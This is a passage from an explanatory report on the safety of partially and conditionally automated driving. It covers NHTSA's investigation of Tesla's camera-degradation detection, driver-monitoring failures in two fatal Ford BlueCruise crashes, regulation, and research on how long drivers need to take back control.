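Tesla had introduced a degradation detection system when it began removing radar in mid-2021. It started work on an update on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported a fatal crash from November 2023. Tesla concluded that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, which does not necessarily mean it would have prevented them. In March 2026 NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

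Tesla has also said that it has largely dealt with glare at the source. According to NHTSA, the company said on an earnings call in April 2025 that its "direct photon-counting" capability eliminates the loss of performance. NHTSA has asked for the tests behind this claim and a list of the cars that have the feature.

Little of Tesla's side of the case is public. Tesla answered NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024) that December but asked the agency to keep the marked parts confidential permanently. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), Tesla argued that competitors could use the material to improve their own cars and that others could use it to "smear Tesla's brand". NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that a later response is entirely confidential. When NHTSA upgraded the case, Tesla did not immediately respond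 to Bloomberg News' request for comment, according to Transport Topics' *NHTSA Escalates Safety Probe of Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving'* (2026).

The agency's latest questions are much more specific. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent on 2 July, contains 24 requests. Several of them ask for the quantities that would settle how good the monitor is:

- the time from when an obscured view first appears to when FSD recognises it, and from then to any alert
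- the conditions that FSD cannot recognise at all
- counts of correct detections, misses and false alarms for both the original monitor and a newer one called Vision Failsafe Ranker
- any increase in misses that resulted from reducing false alarms.

NHTSA also wants everything connected with an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras. Electrek infers that the document almost certainly shows radar detecting things that cameras miss. The title makes that plausible, but the document is not public.

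Other requests concern what drivers believe. NHTSA asks whether Tesla's public statements are accurate, including a post that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". In an earlier email to Tesla, Topka (2025), who directs NHTSA's defects office, expressed concern that a new function could encourage drowsy drivers to use FSD. Such statements and the new function could both lower *u*, the chance that a driver catches a failure the car has not flagged.

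Tesla was due to answer by 12 August, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave it until 23 September for eight of the requests, including those on "Radar Saves Us" and on reducing false alarms. As of early December 2026, the investigation appears to be still open, with no recall and no public version of Tesla's answers. According to Electrek, NHTSA typically completes an engineering analysis within 18 months, so this one would end by about September 2027. NHTSA can then close the case or seek a recall.

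### The cost of too many warnings

One of NHTSA's questions is about Tesla's 2024 decision to change its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and remove the chime. Tesla's reasons are not public. The change made the alert easier to miss, but a company might reasonably choose a quieter alert if the loud one sounded too often when nothing was wrong.

As with emergency braking, false alarms can easily outnumber correct ones because a monitor makes so many judgements. Suppose a monitor judges the cameras once a second and a real failure occurs every 10,000 miles. At 60 mph, that is one failure in 600,000 seconds. A false-alarm rate of 5% per judgement would mean 180 false alarms an hour, which nobody would tolerate. A rate of 0.01% would mean only about one every three hours, but still 60 for every real failure. A driver who has looked up 60 times and found nothing wrong learns to expect nothing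 the next time, so *h* falls. Raising the alarm threshold makes the alarms more believable but lowers *c*.

The harm a false alarm does depends on what it makes the car or the person do. At Level 2, a yellow icon makes the driver glance at it. At Level 3, each false alarm is a takeover request that interrupts whatever the person was doing, and a car that hands back control at every patch of haze offers little advantage over Level 2. If the car slows down by itself, a false alarm may also surprise the driver behind, though that danger may be smaller than designers fear. In July 2026, NHTSA closed a four-year-old evaluation of unexpected slowing in 695,000 Teslas, citing a low demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

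Designers can avoid some of this trade-off by having the car slow gradually as its view shortens. If fog cuts the distance at which the software reliably detects a stopped car to 66 metres, a car travelling at 130 km/h cannot stop in time, but one travelling at about 97 km/h can, assuming a half-second delay and braking at 7 m/s². Slowing gradually does not require a perfect threshold or a quick response from the driver, and if the car slows more than it needs to, the trip takes slightly longer. But the car still has to measure how far it can see, and in the crashes that NHTSA examined, FSD either did not detect that its view was impaired or warned too late.

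## Why do drivers stop watching the road?

When a Level 2 car fails silently, its driver has to notice without any help. In the previous section's model, *u* is the chance that the driver notices, with an invented value of 0.8 for a supervising driver. The real value depends on how well people can watch a machine that nearly always works. Long before cars steered themselves, psychologists doubted that people could do this well.

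### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described the problem in industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. She argued that designers automate a process partly because they regard human operators as unreliable, but can automate only the tasks they know how to specify. The operator must do the rest, including noticing when the automation goes wrong.

People are bad at monitoring automation. Bainbridge, citing experiments that Mackworth published in 1950, wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Operators also lose manual skills that they do not practise. They cannot check each of the computer's decisions, because the computer decides faster than a person can and takes more into account.

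She concluded that an automatic alarm has to watch for rare faults, which led her to ask "who notices when the alarm system is not working properly". In a Level 2 car, that person is the driver. She also doubted the usual remedies. Some plants made operators keep a log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Making the computer fail more often would only teach operators to distrust it.

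The half-hour limit may not fully apply to driving, because it comes from tasks in which almost nothing happens, and drivers have much more to look at. If it did apply, it would be severe, since at the earlier example's rate of one missed object every 10,000 miles, a driver travelling at 60 mph would watch for more than 300 half-hours between misses. Fading vigilance cannot fully explain the two fatal Ford crashes of 2024. Both happened within half an hour of the driver starting the car, in the 26th minute in San Antonio and the 16th in Philadelphia, and both drivers had apparently turned to something else by then.

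*The ironies of human factors* (2025) starts from Bainbridge's paper but argues that human variability is an indispensable asset, not only a liability to control. The San Antonio crash offers some support for this. Shortly before the Ford hit the stationary Honda, a woman driving a Chevrolet without cruise control came up behind the same car and avoided it by quickly changing lanes. People can handle situations that automation misses, at least while they are driving.

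### How uneventful miles build trust

Koopman gives a hypothetical example of how trust grows. If a car stops at only half of all stop signs, its driver will be ready to brake at every one. But after it has stopped at 999 in a row, hardly any driver will be ready to brake when it drives through the thousandth.

Drivers reasonably infer from experience that they can trust the car. If a car misses one object every 10,000 miles on average, the chance of driving 10,000 miles without a miss is (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 37%. More than a third of drivers would therefore see no miss in a typical year, and many of the others would not notice theirs because it had no consequences. Drivers weigh the warning in the owner's manual against all those miles of experience. The San Antonio driver had bought his car new and driven it nearly 12,000 miles, and the NTSB ruled out inexperience as a factor.

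Research reviewed by the NTSB suggests that drivers relax as systems improve. Reagan and colleagues (2025) found considerably more secondary activity, such as using a phone, with a later system that steered for longer without interruption than with an earlier one from the same carmaker. Mueller and colleagues (2024) surveyed owners of three makers' systems and found that between 12% and 52%, depending on the make, were comfortable treating their system as fully self-driving. Owners who were more comfortable also reported doing more things other than driving. The survey cannot establish whether comfort led to these activities, since people who want to use their phones may choose to believe that the car can cope.

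In a newer road study, Mueller and colleagues (2025) recorded how 14 people drove about 12,000 miles with Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 system that required hands on the wheel. On average, a driver received a first hands-off warning every 3.2 miles, or about every three minutes at 60 mph. The group is small, and a driver can take both hands off the wheel while still watching the road, but the figure shows that everyday use often departs from the instructions.

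### Drivers who saw the obstacle and still hit it

Looking at the road is necessary for catching a silent failure, but it may not be enough. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor et al., 2018) reports three test-track experiments with 106 drivers. Each driver supervised a highly reliable automated car for 30 minutes. The vehicle ahead then left the lane, revealing either a stationary car or a garbage bag, and the driver had to step in to avoid hitting it.

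In one study, researchers explained the system's limits and the driver's responsibility beforehand, and the car reminded drivers to supervise. The reminders kept drivers' eyes on the path ahead and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 drivers (28%) still crashed into an object while looking at it. The researchers attribute this to a mismatch of expectations, in which the drivers saw the object but did not understand that they had to act.

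For these drivers, the model's *u* was about 0.72 (95% confidence interval roughly 0.61 to 0.81). If the car flags 90% of its failures, as in the earlier example, lowering *u* from 0.8 to 0.72 raises the share of failures that nobody handles from 3.8% to 4.6%.

The 0.72 figure may not carry over to ordinary roads. People on a test track may assume that the experimenters will keep them safe, and a garbage bag is a less obvious reason to brake than a car. The object also appeared suddenly, which made the task harder than spotting a stopped car from far away. But the reminders kept these drivers more attentive than many on public roads, so the figure is probably a better guide to attentive drivers than to the average owner.

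A follow-up, *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction* (2019), examined the full drives of 54 of the participants and found three patterns of behaviour before the conflict that were associated with crashing. A car might therefore be able to identify a disengaged driver before an emergency, but the patterns came from 54 people on one track and need testing more widely.

### San Antonio, 24 February 2024

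At 9:48 that evening, a Ford Mustang Mach-E was in the centre lane of Interstate 10 with BlueCruise in hands-free mode. The Honda had stopped in the same lane. Investigators could not establish why, but its driver had a blood alcohol level about four times the Texas limit. Street lamps lit the road, and at least some of the Honda's rear lights were probably on. The Ford hit the Honda at 74.7 mph without braking or steering, and the Honda's driver died.

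The Mach-E's driver monitoring system uses a camera on the steering column to estimate where the driver is looking. The NTSB recovered the system's data for the last five seconds. The distances below are calculated from the car's speed.

| Seconds before impact | Driver looking at | Duration | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 to 3.6 | Centre screen | 1.4 s | 47 m |
| 3.6 to 3.2 | Road | 0.4 s | 13 m |
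| 3.2 to 1.6 | Centre screen | 1.6 s | 53 m |
| 1.6 to 1.2 | Road | 0.4 s | 13 m |
| 1.2 to 0.2 | Centre screen | 1.0 s | 33 m |
| 0.2 to 0 | Road | 0.2 s | 7 m |

He looked at the road for one second in total, and never for more than 0.4 seconds at a time. (One passage of the NTSB's report gives 0.4 seconds as the total, but the report's detailed breakdown adds up to one second.) The system still rated him attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence.

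The system warned drivers who looked away continuously for five seconds, but any forward look of at least 0.2 seconds restarted the timer. Because of this flaw, a driver could look away for 4.8 seconds, glance up for 0.2 and repeat this for the whole journey without a warning, looking elsewhere 96% of the time. At 75 mph, a car travels about 160 metres in 4.8 seconds.

Such short glances are not enough to recognise a stopped car. In an experiment by Kosovicheva and colleagues (2022), which the NTSB cites, people who briefly viewed road scenes missed 57% of obvious hazards when only 1% of the scenes contained one. In a simulator study by Horrey and Wickens, drivers took an average of 2 seconds to respond to a hazard after looking away for more than 1.6 seconds, compared with 1.5 seconds after looking away for less than 1.1 seconds.

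These response times suggest that the driver had little time left to react when the recording began. To avoid the Honda by braking, he had to brake fully, at 1 g, starting about 1.9 seconds before impact. With a response time of 1.5 to 2 seconds, he had to recognise the hazard 3.4 to 3.9 seconds before impact, about when he took the first of the three glances. Swerving would have given him a little longer.

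The system had warned the driver twice, 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. Each time he looked up, which ended the alert, and at some point looked back at the screen, where he was apparently following directions to a charging station. The NTSB calculates that he looked away from the road for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. He later told Ford that he had definitely been paying attention to the road. He may well have believed this, since he had repeatedly glanced up.

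The NTSB names the driver's distraction and overreliance on the automation as the probable cause, and the car's failure to detect and respond to the Honda as a contributing factor. Koopman objects to explanations that stop at the driver. He would also ask whether the monitoring system detected the inattention, and whether the car then did anything to reduce the risk. In San Antonio, neither happened in the final five seconds.

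### The phone above the steering wheel

In the Philadelphia crash, the car's monitoring system recorded that the driver was looking ahead for all of the last five seconds before impact. Its camera saved one picture, two seconds before impact, which shows her facing forward with her eyes open, her forearms apparently resting on the wheel and a dark rectangular object in her left hand.

Investigators put a test driver in the same position in an identical car. When he looked at a phone held at the top of the steering wheel, the system consistently classified his gaze as on the windscreen. The camera points at the driver's face, so it cannot detect an object between the top of the wheel and the road. The NTSB's finding that the driver in the crash was probably using a phone is an inference, because investigators never obtained the phone and her records show no call or text at the time.

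The NTSB estimates the Mach-E driver's blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 g/dL, roughly twice Pennsylvania's limit of 0.08, and cannabis may have added to her impairment. The car's driver monitoring detects only distraction. Ford's separate drowsiness feature measures variations in the driver's steering, so it cannot operate while the car steers itself.

Alcohol makes it harder to say how much the automation contributed to a crash, because drunk drivers also hit stationary cars when driving by hand. Koopman describes an apparent trend of people buying advanced Level 2 systems to drive them home after drinking. If that is right, the automation could lead to more drunk journeys even if it made each one somewhat safer.

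### What monitoring can and cannot detect

Carmakers combine several methods of keeping drivers engaged, and each has a characteristic weakness.

| Method | What triggers it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Steering-torque sensing | No force on the wheel | A weight can imitate a hand, and a hand on the wheel does not mean eyes on the road |
| Gaze camera | Head or eyes turned away | Sunglasses can hide the eyes, and a phone can sit in the line of sight |
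| Cumulative glance rule | Too much time looking away within a set period | A driver can face the road without thinking about it |
| Escalating alerts | No response to the previous alert | A brief glance can end the sequence |
| Lockout | Ignored or repeated warnings | It depends on the sensors detecting the lapses |

Torque sensing is the weakest form of driver monitoring. In the 2016 crash in Williston, Florida, the first fatal Level 2 crash that the NTSB investigated, Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the trip and detected the driver's hands on the wheel for 25 seconds. A gaze camera is clearly better because it measures something much closer to attention. However, the drivers in Victor and colleagues' study would have passed both tests, because their hands were on the wheel and their eyes were on the obstacle.

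Better rules could still have helped in both Ford crashes. Euro NCAP gives its top ratings only to cars that warn drivers after they look away for three seconds, or for a total of 10 seconds within any 30. That total resets only when the driver looks ahead for two seconds. The San Antonio driver looked away for at least 14 of the last 30 seconds before the crash, so a car that followed this rule would probably have warned him again, unless he had looked at the road for two seconds during that time. Euro NCAP also expects cars to detect a phone held near the top of the wheel.

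BlueCruise escalates its warnings by adding a chime, then a continuous sound and a vibration, and finally brakes the car to a crawl or a stop. Neither Ford driver triggered anything beyond the first chime. The sequence works well for a driver who has fallen asleep but poorly for one who keeps glancing up. A lockout, which makes the feature unavailable for a time, gives such a driver a reason to keep watching the road if it counts short lapses as well as ignored alarms. The car also has to withdraw its help gradually, because switching off steering assistance while the driver is looking at a screen would create a new danger.

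Designers can also give the driver more to do. The NTSB cites work by Fuchs and colleagues (2024) in which letting drivers share the steering kept them more engaged but made lane keeping less precise. Shared steering requires hands on the wheel, so it conflicts with the hands-free driving that carmakers now sell.

De Winter and colleagues at Delft University of Technology tried a more radical design in a simulator study with 91 participants. The person drives, and the car takes over if an eye tracker detects distraction. The car does not announce when the backup is active, so that drivers do not come to rely on it. Drivers no longer have to supervise the car, the task Bainbridge thought impossible, but they lose most of the convenience that people pay for.

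### Recommendations and rules

The NTSB (2026) made six new recommendations in letters dated 14 April 2026. It cannot impose them, but it asked for replies within 90 days.

- The US Department of Transportation should issue guidelines for Level 2 systems that cover driver engagement, misuse, maximum speeds and the use of other safety systems alongside them.
- NHTSA should require driver monitoring that warns about accumulated short glances, distinguishes the road from a phone in front of it, and times its alerts to keep eyes-off-road time to a minimum.
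- NHTSA should require cars with Level 2 systems to record data about those systems.
- NHTSA should also require such cars to notify the manufacturer of reportable crashes.
- Ford should make the same improvements to driver monitoring in its new cars.
- Ford should keep automatic emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is running, and set tighter limits on speeding.

The last item concerns settings that Ford had left to drivers, who could switch emergency braking off and still use BlueCruise, and could set the speed-limiting cruise control to as much as 20 mph over the limit. The recommendation on driver monitoring follows one from 2020, when the NTSB asked NHTSA and SAE International to develop performance standards together. NHTSA told investigators that SAE had shown little interest, and the United States still has no such standard.

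European rules go further. The EU has required camera-based distraction warnings in new models since 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026, whether or not they have driving automation. UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, sets approval requirements for Level 2 systems, which it calls driver control assistance systems. These systems must monitor the driver's engagement, escalate their warnings and respond if the driver stays disengaged.

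China plans its own mandatory standard. Its industry ministry published a draft for comment in September 2025 that includes driver monitoring and has a proposed starting date of 1 January 2027. Chinese and European regulators treat driver engagement as part of what they approve, while American rules largely leave it to the carmaker.

### Does partial automation reduce crashes?

There is good evidence that collision warning and automatic emergency braking prevent crashes, but much weaker evidence that Level 2 automation adds to their benefit. Cicchino (2024), in an IIHS study that the NTSB describes, compared Nissan Rogues from 2017 to 2019 and BMWs from 2013 to 2017 that had Level 2 systems with the same or similar cars that had only crash-avoidance features. After she controlled for headlight quality, visibility and other factors, the cars with Level 2 did not crash less often. IIHS's sister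 organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), reached much the same conclusion from insurance claims for the same two makes.

Manufacturers' figures look far better. For the third quarter of 2025, Tesla reported one crash per 6.36 million miles with Autopilot in use and one per 993,000 miles without it. But drivers use such systems mostly on motorways, which have fewer crashes per mile than other roads. The invented figures below describe a system that has no effect on safety.

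| Invented example | Crashes per million miles | Share of automated miles | Share of manual miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorways | 0.25 | 90% | 30% |
| Other roads | 1.25 | 10% | 70% |
| Overall crashes per million miles | – | 0.35 | 0.95 |

The automated miles appear 63% safer, although on any given road the system makes no difference. Other factors also make automation look safer. Drivers tend to switch it off in heavy rain or confusing roadworks, so the manual miles include more of the hardest driving. Teslas are also newer than the average car and have different owners, which affects comparisons with the national average. Autopilot may still have a benefit, but Tesla's comparison cannot separate that benefit from the effect of where and when people use it.

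The insurance-based studies avoid much of this problem by comparing similar cars, but they generally record whether a car has the system, not whether it was on. In the example, about 8% of crashes in manual driving happen on motorways. A system that ran on every motorway mile and halved motorway crashes would therefore lower the car's overall crash rate by only 4%. A study could easily miss a change of that size in either direction. The cars in Cicchino's study are also old, and newer systems may both miss fewer objects and encourage more distraction. On the fairest reading, nobody has demonstrated a safety benefit from Level 2 automation itself, and any effect on a car's total crashes, good or bad, is probably modest.

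### What the US crash reports show

Since 2021, NHTSA has required manufacturers to report certain crashes if a Level 2 system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. These include crashes that kill someone, send someone to hospital, set off an airbag or involve a pedestrian or cyclist. By the end of 2025, Tesla had filed 2,439 reports, about 85% of the total, while Ford had filed 35 and nine carmakers had each filed fewer than 10.

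These counts are weak evidence of whose system is safer. Most of Tesla's reports begin with data that its cars send automatically. Ford's data programmes did not transmit whether an airbag had deployed, so the company learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, from the NTSB. More than half of new cars from the other large manufacturers can steer and control their speed at the same time, so the NTSB thinks many crashes probably go unreported. The reports also lack the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate.

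Redactions limit what an individual crash report can show. On 25 March 2026, a Tesla Model Y turning left in Batavia, Illinois, collided with an oncoming pickup truck, and a passenger in the Tesla died. Tesla's filing lists the system's status as "Verified Engaged" and the car's speed as 24 mph (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla confirms Full Self-Driving was active in a crash*). Tesla withheld the account of the crash, the software version and whether the road was within the system's operational design domain. Lambert infers that the system was Full Self-Driving because basic Autopilot does not turn at junctions. This inference is sound, but it doesn't establish whether the software or the driver made the turn.

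Reporters have found other cases by matching redacted filings with police and news reports. *Data confirms Autopilot/FSD was active in crash that killed a mother* (Lambert, 2026) describes a Model Y that left a highway in Alabama. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) covers two Teslas that were stopped in live traffic lanes, and *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reports three more deadly collisions. The filings can confirm that Tesla reported the system as engaged, but not that it caused the crash, because the reporting rule covers a 30-second period in which a car at 60 mph travels half a mile and a driver can take over or switch the system off.

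The published parts also do not show where the driver was looking. In the San Antonio case, investigators had to remove the monitoring module from the wrecked Ford, and Ford had to decrypt its data with a tool that is not sold commercially.

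## How long does a person need to take back control?

A warning helps only if the driver can act on it in time. The earlier model used an invented value of 0.98 for *h*, the chance that the person handles a failure the car has flagged. The real value depends on how the person's takeover time compares with the time budget. Takeover time runs from the takeover request to the person's first deliberate control input. The time budget runs from the request to the moment the car reaches the hazard or its limit. UN Regulation 157 generally gives a Level 3 driver 10 seconds before the car starts a minimal risk manoeuvre, but many experiments have allowed 7 seconds or less.

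### The steps of a takeover

A driver reading on a tablet has to notice the signal to take over, look up, put the tablet down, and get their hands and feet to the controls. They also have to work out what is happening, including what is behind them and in the next lane. Then they have to choose between braking and steering, act, and bring the car back to a steady course. The steps overlap, and people do not always take them in this order.

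In *Takeover Times in Highly Automated Driving (Level 3)*, Kuehn, Vogelpohl and Vollrath timed several of the steps in a driving simulator with 60 people aged 20 to 76. Some participants played Tetris on a tablet while the car drove itself along a motorway at 120 km/h.

| Step | When 90% of highly distracted drivers had done it |
|---|---|
| First look at the road | 3–4 s |
| Hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals | 6–7 s |
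| Automation switched off | 7–8 s |
| First look at the mirror and speedometer | 12–15 s |

The first touch of the wheel is therefore a poor measure of readiness. Many drivers took the wheel, and even switched the automation off, before checking what was behind them or how fast they were going. Even the times in the last row may be too short, because a glance at the mirror doesn't prove that the driver has understood the traffic. However, automation accounts for only part of the 12 to 15 seconds. People who had been driving by hand all along also took several seconds to make these checks, and distracted drivers using automation took up to 5 seconds longer.

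Drivers differed widely at every step. They could save some of the takeover time if they did not have to put down a phone or tablet, according to UDV's *Takeover times in highly automated driving (level3)*, a summary by the German insurers' research body, which ran the study with the university in Braunschweig.

Researchers also disagree about when a takeover is complete. Some stop timing when the driver presses a button to switch the automation off, and others when the driver turns the wheel by 2 degrees or presses the brake pedal by 10%, so two studies can report different takeover times for the same behaviour.

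### The average of 129 studies

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with a total of 4,556 participants. The studies gave 520 average takeover times, one for each group or condition. The mean of these averages was 2.72 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds and a range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

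Comparing conditions within the same experiment gives the best evidence of what makes drivers faster or slower.

| Change in conditions | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer time budget | +1.35 s |
| Task on a handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed before the request | +1.19 s |
| Visual task without a handheld device | +0.29 s |
| A takeover request instead of none | −0.58 s |
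| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual signal alone | −1.41 s |

The figures for closed eyes and for sound or vibration are each based on five or fewer studies. Age had no consistent effect, perhaps because older drivers react more slowly but are more cautious. Individual skills may matter more. *Highly automated driving*, a study of visual attention and takeover, found that hand-eye coordination helped predict who would take over successfully.

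The first row is easy to misread because a short takeover time may reflect an emergency rather than a good system. Drivers with more time take longer because they can check their mirrors and adjust their position first. For the same reason, the average of 2.72 seconds does not measure how long a person needs. The average is also too low, because the studies left out participants who never responded.

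Crashes depend mostly on the slowest drivers. Suppose takeover times follow a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses, with an invented mean of 3 seconds and standard deviation of 1.5 seconds. About 9% of drivers would take more than 5 seconds, 2% more than 7 seconds and 0.3% more than 10 seconds. With a 7-second budget, *h* could be at most about 0.98, even if everyone who responded within 7 seconds avoided the hazard. In practice it would be lower, because a driver who starts braking after 6.5 seconds has almost no time left to slow down. A curve fitted to alert volunteers also doesn't account for drivers who have fallen asleep and may not respond at all.

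Zhang and colleagues accept this limit, and warn against using their results to set a safe time budget.

### Short and long time budgets

Much of this research follows the experimental design of *Take over!* (Gold, Damböck and colleagues, 2013). BMW employees did a visual task on a tablet while a simulated car drove them along a motorway at 120 km/h. The vehicle ahead then swerved, revealing a crash that blocked the lane, and a takeover request sounded either 5 or 7 seconds before the car would reach the crash. Another group drove manually and faced the same situation without a warning.

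| Average result | 5-second budget | 7-second budget |
|---|---|---|
| First braking, after automation | 2.06 s | 3.10 s |
| First steering, after automation | 2.27 s | 3.65 s |
| Peak acceleration, after automation | 6.8 m/s² | 5.7 m/s² |
| Peak acceleration, driving by hand | 2.9 m/s² | 1.8 m/s² |

Drivers who braked used about half of the two extra seconds before touching the pedal and had the other half for the manoeuvre itself. With 5 seconds, drivers checked their mirrors and blind spot less often, and three stopped completely or swerved onto the hard shoulder unnecessarily. Only a minority looked over their shoulder under either time limit. The next lane was empty, but Gold and colleagues point out that there could have been collisions if other cars had been in it.

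Even with 7 seconds to take over, drivers who had been using the automation manoeuvred much more harshly than people driving by hand. The groups were small (15 and 13 drivers after automation, 5 and 8 driving by hand), and the difference in acceleration between the 5-second and 7-second budgets could be due to chance. The difference between automated and manual driving is more convincing because it appeared with both budgets.

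People take much longer when there is no emergency. In *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers to resume control in non-urgent conditions on a simulated motorway at 70 mph. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, and were slower and more variable when they had been reading a newspaper. A car at that speed covers about 800 metres in 25.7 seconds. The slowest driver could probably have been faster, but had no reason to hurry. In *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues compared the medians with and without time pressure and put the typical difference at 2.1 to 3.5 seconds.

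This matters for routine handovers, such as leaving a motorway. In the University of Southampton's *'Takeover time' in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), Eriksson warns that designers who base handover times on emergency experiments may rush drivers into swerving or braking hard on a clear road. His co-author, Stanton, wants designers to allow for the whole range of drivers instead of the average one. This has little downside at a motorway exit, because the exit is on the car's map.

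### What happens on real roads

Only 5 of the 129 studies in the meta-analysis used a real car. Participants may react more slowly in a simulator than on the road because nobody can get hurt, but other features of the experiments make them faster. According to de Winter, Stanton and Eisma (2021), in *Is the take-over paradigm a mere convenience?*, the average session lasted 51 minutes, which gives people little chance to become drowsy, and many participants took over several times. Two of the three had contributed major studies to the kind of research they criticise.

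These biases work in opposite directions, so simulators cannot establish how many seconds drivers need on the road. They are better at showing which conditions make drivers take back control faster or slower.

Pipkorn, Dozza and Tivesten (2022), in *Driver Visual Attention Before and After Take-Over Requests During Automated Driving*, studied takeovers on public roads around Gothenburg. Thirty Volvo employees sat at the wheel of a car that seemed to drive itself, but a person in the back seat drove it with hidden controls, a set-up known as a Wizard of Oz study. The participants could read or use their phones. At each takeover request, they had 6 seconds to switch the automation off by pressing two buttons on the steering wheel.

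In *Driver response to take-over requests in real traffic* (Pipkorn, Tivesten and colleagues, 2023), 37% of drivers' gaze was on the road at the moment of the request. One second later it was 8%, because most drivers looked at the instrument display, where a message and a shrinking bar had appeared. Attention to the road took at least 15 seconds to return to the level of manual driving, about 71%, and practice did not help noticeably over each driver's four requests. Every driver switched the automation off within 10 seconds, so they were responsible for the car for at least 5 seconds, or more than 110 metres at 80 km/h, before their attention had recovered.

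The drivers may not have needed 15 seconds, because nothing dangerous happened after the requests and the display drew their eyes from the road. They also believed that the person in the back would step in if something went wrong. But the study shows that a driver can complete a takeover, by the usual definition, while paying less attention to the road than an ordinary driver does.

Participants in a more recent road study were much more attentive. For *How should drivers’ use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues (2026) put eight expert assessors from the Dutch driving test organisation in the back of a car with a dummy steering wheel and a live view of the road. A hidden professional driver drove through real traffic jams while the assessors treated the car as a Level 3 system and thought aloud. They received 54 non-urgent and 34 urgent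 takeover requests, and took over 43 more times without being asked, often to keep up with the traffic.

The assessors did not have to watch the road, but nearly all of them kept doing so. They checked their mirrors as soon as a takeover request came and wanted to know why. When they could not see a reason, they were confused and searched for a hazard. One said that "hands-off, brain-off" did not work for him. But another described reaching for the buttons automatically when the screen turned red, although he may not have been ready.

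Eight experts cannot show how ordinary drivers behave. One of them attributed his alertness to his profession, and having to talk about the traffic probably kept them all watching it. Frequent requests may also have made it easier to stay attentive than to keep switching between tasks. Bazilinskyy and colleagues present the assessors' behaviour as a standard for driving tests, which seems the right use for it. The Volvo employees' behaviour is a more plausible forecast of what people will do on a long commute, since they could use their phones freely and did not have to describe the traffic.

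### Announced faults and silent errors

De Winter and colleagues calculate that 93% of the takeover times in the meta-analysis came after the car asked the driver to take over. On the road, people often have to act without a request. De Winter and colleagues cite an analysis of 159,840 occasions on which automated test cars returned to human control. In three-quarters of them, the safety driver stepped in before the car asked. Some of those drivers may have been over-cautious, but research still seems to have neglected takeovers without a request.

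The German inspection company DEKRA and the Technical University of Dresden tested both cases with the same 49 people, aged 18 to 56. In the experiment, described in DEKRA's *Great Need for Research into Human Takeover from Automated Driving* (2024), participants rode round a test track for 40 minutes. They thought the car was driving itself, but a safety driver in the passenger seat was steering it with a joystick behind a partition. Participants read, answered emails or did something else of their choice, as a Level 3 driver may.

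After several uneventful laps, each participant received a takeover request. For some, the display reported a sensor malfunction, while for others the request had no apparent cause. When the instruction was clear, participants took an average of 5.1 seconds to put their hands on the wheel, though four people made no attempt to take control. That is nearly twice the average takeover time in the meta-analysis, even though hands usually reach the wheel before the first deliberate input.

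A few minutes later, the car drifted slowly into the oncoming lane with no warning. Of the 49 participants, 46 had published results, and none of them took over in time. Six took over slightly late, when the car was already partly in the oncoming lane, and 40 were too late or did not react at all. The 95% upper bound on the success rate is therefore about 6%. This result supports setting *u*, the chance of catching a silent failure, to zero for a driver who is looking away, as in the earlier model.

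After the first request, participants spent about 44% of the time watching the traffic or the car's controls, up from 35%, but they still missed the drift. However, a slow drift is easy to overlook, and the two tests differed in more than the warning. DEKRA timed how long participants took to put their hands on the wheel in the first test and judged the car's position in the second.

An earlier experiment by the same partners is a fairer comparison of drivers who watch the road and drivers who do not. According to TU Dresden's *Automated driving* (2022), 36 people experienced three kinds of silent error, in which the car drove over the line at a stop sign, drifted towards the oncoming lane or swerved to avoid an obstacle that was not there. Depending on the error, 58% to 89% of takeovers failed among people doing a task on a tablet, and 24% to 61% failed among people who only had to monitor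 the car.

For the monitoring group, *u* was therefore between 0.39 and 0.76, below the 0.8 assumed for a supervising driver. If the car flags 90% of its failures and *h* is 0.98, lowering *u* from 0.8 to 0.39 would raise the share of failures that nobody handles from 3.8% to 7.9%. For the tablet group, *u* was between 0.11 and 0.42, above the zero assumed in the model, so distracted drivers do catch some silent failures when the car does something they can see or feel. If the car fails to detect another vehicle, it keeps driving as before, so the driver gets no such cue.

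UC Davis' *Human-Autonomy Teaming and Takeover Performance in Automated Driving Systems* describes a simulator study with 72 participants. The probability of a collision was 6% with a timely takeover warning and up to 52% without one.

### From seconds to metres

A car has to recognise a problem early enough to give the driver the full time budget. If that budget is 10 seconds, the car travels 167 metres in that time at 60 km/h, the original top speed for Level 3 systems under UN Regulation 157, and 361 metres at 130 km/h, the current top speed.

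| Time | Distance at 60 km/h | Distance at 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 2.72 s, the average in the meta-analysis | 45 m | 98 m |
| 5 s | 83 m | 181 m |
| 7 s | 117 m | 253 m |
| 10 s | 167 m | 361 m |
| 15 s | 250 m | 542 m |

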